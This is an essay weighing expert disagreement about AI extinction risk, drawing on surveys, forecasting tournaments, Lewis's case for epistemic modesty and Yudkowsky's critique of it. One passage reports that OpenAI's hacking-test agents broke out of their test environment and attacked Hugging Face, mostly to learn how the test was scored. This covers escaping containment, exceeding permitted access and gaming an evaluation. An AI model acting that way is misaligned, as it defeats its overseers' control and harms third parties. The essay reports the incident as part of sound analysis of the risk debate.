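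Geoffrey Hinton, whose research did much to make modern AI possible, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He said it could happen through new viruses or cyberattacks, and pointed out that people have never before made anything that may soon be smarter than they are. These reasons don't lead to 10% in particular, so his figure is a judgement he can't fully explain, though he doesn't say that he sees something other people miss.

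The researchers at AI companies who spoke out that month stress their sincerity, which matters because many outsiders suspect that talk of doom is advertising. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He puts the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists higher estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and reportedly 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

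The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, says in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the strongest answer it can give two prominent sceptics is "our entire corpus". Many people who have thought about a subject for years would say much the same. A body of work may be too long for an opponent to absorb in an evening, but he can read it if he wants to, and it isn't private evidence. The group also lists the points it disputes:

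- whether advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy once it exists
- whether there are firm speed limits on AI progress
- whether superintelligence is a meaningless or impossible idea
- whether people can keep AI safe by controlling it, without making it share their aims

### What the sceptics claim

The two sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity. Berkman Klein Center's *ai normal technology* (2025) quotes them as saying that this isn't meant to understate its effects. They object to treating AI as "a separate species", which they think both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts do. They argue for this in public, have debated members of the AI Futures Project, and don't claim any special insight.

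Narayanan does appeal to knowledge that is hard to pass on, but it belongs to other people. In one of his slides, he says that people who work in a field know much more than AI experts do about what AI can and can't do for their work. A radiologist, for instance, may well have a feel for the parts of her job that a list of tasks leaves out. His example is Hinton's remark in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says that nobody seems to have found an ability that lets radiologists read scans better than AI does, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. So Hinton may have been largely right about what AI could do but wrong about what would happen to the profession.

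A worker's knowledge of her own job is most useful for judging how AI will affect that job, and less useful for judging whether a future system could escape human control, since no one has learned that from their job.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He thinks the biggest danger is that a few companies or governments will control AI, "because it will mediate all of our information diet", as TVW quotes him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current methods, argues mainly from mistakes that AI systems make on problems unlike those they were trained on. Other people can look for these mistakes too. After decades of work, either man might have a researcher's feel for what today's methods can't do, but their public case against the methods doesn't depend on it.

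Some sceptics complain that the worried side has too little evidence that others can examine. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers, such as AI in nuclear plants, need rigorous assessment.

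The written reasons on the institute's panel are ordinary arguments, though superforecasters might seem the most likely to rely on a hunch, since they have watched many predicted disasters fail to arrive. Insider.gr quotes one participant who thought that the most plausible routes to deaths on that scale would probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Anyone can also count how often past warnings came true. It is harder to explain why warnings about AI belong in the same category as, say, failed predictions of mass famine, and on that point a forecaster may have little to offer beyond her own sense that the cases are alike.

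### What laboratory staff know

Staff at AI companies have evidence that outsiders lack, including unreleased models and unpublished test results. They could describe this evidence, but they keep quiet because of contracts, commercial interest or caution.

Private evidence can become public, as it did after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking skills when they broke out of their closed environment. It invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Once the investigators published their findings, a sceptic could weigh the same facts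 as an OpenAI engineer.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years training models there and at OpenAI, says that insiders also hold back their opinions. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose words for the press that "sound sensible" but express fear to him in private. If he is right, outsiders who go by public statements underestimate how worried these people are. But his post has made their fear public, and it may rest on arguments that outsiders have already read.

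Other insiders have supported him. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, said he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Palisade Research, a non-profit, has filmed interviews with 22 current and former laboratory staff and published 12 of them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong tells viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to take part, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

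Not everyone who works with the most advanced models comes away afraid. Coxon himself says that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic, who work with comparable systems, understand those stakes well.

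## Whether either side's private evidence about AI counts for more

The staff who have access to unreleased models disagree too, so that access doesn't settle the dispute. A side that claims better evidence has to show that it has evidence the other side lacks and can't match, without assuming that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe.

Each side knows things that the other tends not to. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who research or build AI how well they knew various ideas. Only 21% knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with almost any goal will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew a lot about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves,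 compared with 41% of the rest. The most worried people, however, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research, but people who are already worried may be more likely to read it. When Field had participants read a short passage about AI, their opinions hardly changed. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied, and fewer than a dozen were safety researchers. In any case, this knowledge isn't private, because anyone can learn in a minute what instrumental convergence means.

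If one side had important facts that the other lacked, the two would probably argue a good deal about facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one. About 40% of the basic disagreements were over what causes what, 26% were over forecasts, and only 19% were over present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. The method depends on language models sorting the premises correctly, and the guests on one podcast are an odd sample. But the worried people and sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's long exchange also differed mainly over forecasts and causes.

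One of the pairs was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could repair the damage done by bad ones. Any private evidence that either man has on these questions is mostly his own sense of which story is more plausible. Each could criticize the other's imagination, as too limited in LeCun's case or too active in Yampolskiy's, but neither could show this without first showing who is right about AI.

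### Sincere opponents and an event without precedent

According to Field, Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Each may find the other's figure as absurd as a friend's claim that your share of a restaurant bill is $450. But you can stand firm against your friend because they are much more likely to be joking or drunk than to have made such a gross mistake. The two sides of the AI dispute have soberly said the same things for years, and it is very easy to make an honest mistake about the future of technology.

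Neither side can appeal to the kind of intuition that experienced nurses have, either. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition were a regular environment and plenty of feedback. Nobody has watched a superintelligent system escape human control, and if one killed everyone, nobody could learn from it.

The conditions may hold for narrower judgements. A researcher who trains models can guess whether a new one will pass a test and often find out the same day. After hundreds of guesses, she may have a feel for what the next model can do, even if she can't explain it, and an outsider should give her judgement some weight. It doesn't follow that she can tell whether a much more capable system would turn on its makers.

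Her skill can still affect the larger question by changing one step in the argument. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will outdo human researchers this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Ignoring other routes to disaster, his overall estimate of catastrophe is 1%. If she convinces him that the first figure should be 60%, his estimate rises to 6%. She has given him no reason to change the second figure, about which her practice has taught her much less.

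### How the answer depends on the starting point

Suppose a worried person at 20% and a sceptic at 1% (both figures are invented) each grant that the other's sense of plausibility is as good as their own, and they try to combine their evidence. In the odds model, we multiply their odds, 1 to 4 and 1 to 99, and divide by the odds they shared before either had any private evidence.

| Shared starting point | Effect of the worried person's evidence | Effect of the sceptic's evidence | Combined estimate |
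|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | raised the odds about 25-fold | none | 20% |
| 5% | raised the odds about 5-fold | cut the odds about 5-fold | 4.6% |
| 20% | none | cut the odds about 25-fold | 1% |

So the same two opinions can support the worried person, the sceptic or something in between. More extreme starting points can put the combined estimate outside the range of the two opinions. If both people started at 0.1%, even the sceptic's evidence has made him more worried, and their combined estimate should be 72%. If they started at 50%, the evidence has reassured both, and their combined estimate should be 0.25%.

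The model requires a shared starting point, and people in this dispute don't have one. A sceptic might start from the fact that no technology has ever come close to wiping out humanity, while a worried person might start from what has usually happened to animals when a more intelligent species arrived. In Koçak and colleagues' comparison, LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that with extinction there is no second chance. So part of the disagreement is about whether the history of technology is the right place to start.

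The model also assumes that the two people's evidence is independent. Most of what well-informed people know about AI is public, so much of it belongs in the shared starting point, and their private evidence is probably smaller than their disagreement suggests.

### Public reasons to prefer one side

Someone might instead try to break the symmetry by comparing the people on each side. The comparison wouldn't be private evidence, but we could use it to judge whose impressions to trust.

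Hands-on experience is an obvious candidate for private evidence that counts for more. In Field's survey, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Industry engineers and researchers averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. These averages are only weak evidence that people who build AI see less to fear in it, because fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry. Many of the laboratory staff who have recently spoken out also build AI.

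Past forecasts seem more promising because anyone can check them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that now have answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests, including when it would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts, who were more worried about it, did so by less.

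The four results count somewhat in the experts' favour on the speed of AI progress, but they are closer to one result, since all of them reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Experts also expected more from green technology than superforecasters did, and were less accurate there. They predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because experts expect rapid progress in their own fields. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was unrelated to how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

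Individuals have records too, and Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collects bad predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky. At about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by about 2010. In 2008 he expected a few programmers with little computing power to create an AI that would quickly transform the world, but progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked the failures. He concludes that Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom deserves no more weight than the opinion of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

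Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that a mixed record comes with being early, and that others have cleaner records because they never made any big claims. Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. That seems right. Yudkowsky's record is a reason to doubt his 99%, but not to doubt people who reached 10% by other arguments. Sceptics have made mistakes too. Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, praised a project to build AI from hand-written rules that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel later said that he should have either dropped his post's claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

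Each side also accuses the other of having money at stake. AI companies may talk about doom because it makes their products sound powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation. Charities that warn about AI need donors who are worried about it. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who works on catastrophic biological risks, proposes a useful test for such accusations in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017). Anyone who dismisses experts as biased should ask, "How are you better?" The bias must be one she doesn't share, and bad enough to make the experts worse judges than she is overall. Drug companies are biased, for instance, but they still gain from finding drugs that work. By this test, financial interest is a reason to discount a press release but rarely a reason to prefer one side's experts to the other's.

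Finally, people choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. Most philosophers of religion are theists, though most philosophers aren't, and Lewis discounts the specialists' opinion for this reason. The effect could be strong in AI safety too. Suppose that 1,000 people hear the argument for an AI catastrophe and 100 find it convincing. If half of those 100 and 1% of the other 900 make AI safety their career, the field will have 50 worried people and 9 sceptics. An outsider would see that about 85% of the specialists were worried, and might not realise that 90% of those who heard the argument had rejected it. But people who think AI is safe are also more likely to build it, so the opinions of its builders have the same problem.

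It would be more informative to know how many people changed their minds after they entered a field, and in which direction. Lewis suggests a similar test for a dispute from the early 1940s, when most experts on explosives would have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while the physicists building one knew better. An outsider could have asked which group changed its mind after the two had talked. The institute arranged such a conversation about AI, and neither side changed its mind.

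### The argument over modesty

Lewis wrote his essay for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities in which much of the worry about AI developed. He argues that on nearly every question, you should give your own conviction no more weight than one other peer's, and that you should usually adopt what would be the idealised consensus of experts. In his main example, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident, though each has heard all the other's reasons. An outsider who knew only their figures, and that they were equals, would settle on 60%. If he did this for 10,000 trees, he would be more accurate than if he always sided with Adam or always with Beatrice. Lewis thinks that Adam and Beatrice should settle on 60% too.

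He applies this to people who think they have private evidence, such as a new insight. They should estimate what the experts would think after hearing it, then publish it and see how the experts respond. If the experts are persuaded, the insight was as good as it seemed. If the experts barely change their minds, the person who had it should have less confidence in it.

The worried side has more or less taken this test by publishing its arguments, with mixed results. AI researchers have become more worried in recent surveys, but superforecasters have barely moved. AI models also improved over those years, so the arguments may not be what changed the researchers' minds. And the test can't help someone with an insight she can't communicate, since she can't publish it.

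Lewis's advice also depends on which experts one asks. In the surveys already described, AI researchers gave a higher median than the institute's experts, who gave a higher one than superforecasters, though the questions weren't identical. Lewis admits that choosing among groups of experts takes judgement, and that this makes modesty work less well. He also admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently give it up. He makes an exception for modesty itself, which he concedes is inelegant.

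Yudkowsky attacked modesty the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. When Lewis posted his essay online as Thrasymachus, one reader stressed that Yudkowsky's target was wider than Lewis's strong version of modesty. One of Yudkowsky's arguments starts from the fact that people who are dreaming usually think they are awake. Suppose a third of all the moments at which people think they are awake occur in dreams. If you may consider only what you share with everyone who thinks she is awake, you should believe there is a one-in-three chance that you are dreaming now. Yudkowsky finds this absurd. He thinks you can use everything you know about your present experience, even if a dreamer would claim to know as much.

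He is right about dreaming, and the example shows that private evidence can be excellent even when people without it say the same things. The evidence is excellent here because being awake is different from dreaming, and people who are awake can tell. Nobody has shown that people who are right about AI have different impressions from people who are wrong.

Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. One person he asked answered, "Just no." If modest people can say that, Yudkowsky asks, why can't he say it about a popular view in physics? Lewis's answer is to give theism a probability of about 10%, because most believers didn't reach their belief independently and able people who have thought about it are mostly atheists. That is a reasonable way to treat other people's opinions as evidence, but it requires a good deal of his own judgement about whose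 opinions to count.

Yudkowsky and Lewis agree that people should defer to those who have proved to be better judges. Yudkowsky once disagreed with his colleague Anna Salamon about how to teach a lesson. He heard her reasons, decided that he was the better judge and spent about two months on a script that failed. He has hesitated to disagree with her since. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book, he warns that sloppy thinkers will find experts incompetent wherever they look. Neither side of the AI dispute has been able to prove that it is the better judge of the long-term risk.

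*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects to modesty on the grounds that if we had to treat everyone we talk to as an equal and give up whatever we couldn't prove to them, we would have almost no beliefs left, since a radical sceptic doubts even that the external world exists. This is a good objection to a rule that requires proof, but conciliationists ask only that we lower our confidence in proportion to how reliable the other person is. Few people have reason to think a radical sceptic is as reliable as they are about the external world.

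A more practical objection is that deference can hide evidence. A commenter on Lewis's essay describes an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each leaning towards the average of the earlier guesses. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight, because earlier observations count for more. For example, if there are two people and the second gives equal weight to her own observation and the first person's guess, the average of the two guesses is three-quarters the first person's observation and one-quarter hers.

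Estimates of AI risk could go wrong in the same way, since people who publish them have usually read everyone else's. Lewis's remedy is for each person to keep two credences, one "by my lights", based only on her own assessment, and one "all things considered", which also takes everyone else's into account. She should normally publish the first and believe the second. On this view, Yudkowsky can say that disaster is nearly certain by his lights, but he should not believe that it is nearly certain.

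### Acting while the estimates still differ

People can often agree about what to do without agreeing on the probability. Garfinkel was arguing against excessive fear, but he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent and called that "still extremely high". A 1% chance that everyone dies means about 80 million expected deaths. A cheap measure that cut the risk by a tenth would be well worth taking if the risk were 1%, and more so if it were 20%. A sceptic at 1% could therefore support testing dangerous models before their release.

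Measures with large downsides are harder to justify. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a long halt to AI development would halve the risk of extinction, but that losing the medicines and wealth AI would have brought is as bad as a 3% chance of extinction. The halt is then worthwhile only if the risk without it is above 6%. Of the three combined estimates in the table, only 20% is high enough.

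Ngo and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued about this in the comments on Garfinkel's post. Ngo thought that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, this would rarely change which AI safety projects were worth funding, and that what mattered was whether he had identified the right considerations. Shah replied that some decisions depend heavily on the probability. Work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity matters in the long run only if AI doesn't do so first. If AI is 99.99% likely to wipe out humanity, such work has only a ten-thousandth of the value it would have if AI posed no such risk, but if the chance is below 50%, it keeps more than half its value. Another commenter added that people who work on AI often push in opposite directions, with a great deal at stake on both sides, so someone who is badly wrong about the risk may do harm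 rather than just too little good.

It also matters whether a person is choosing for herself or for others. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks that economists should develop their own theories independently of the consensus, but that an economist who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy. Similarly, a researcher who is sure that others underrate the danger of AI can reasonably spend her career on it, because somebody should investigate the possibility that she is right. She would need a much better reason to impose a halt on everyone else when her equals reject her estimate.
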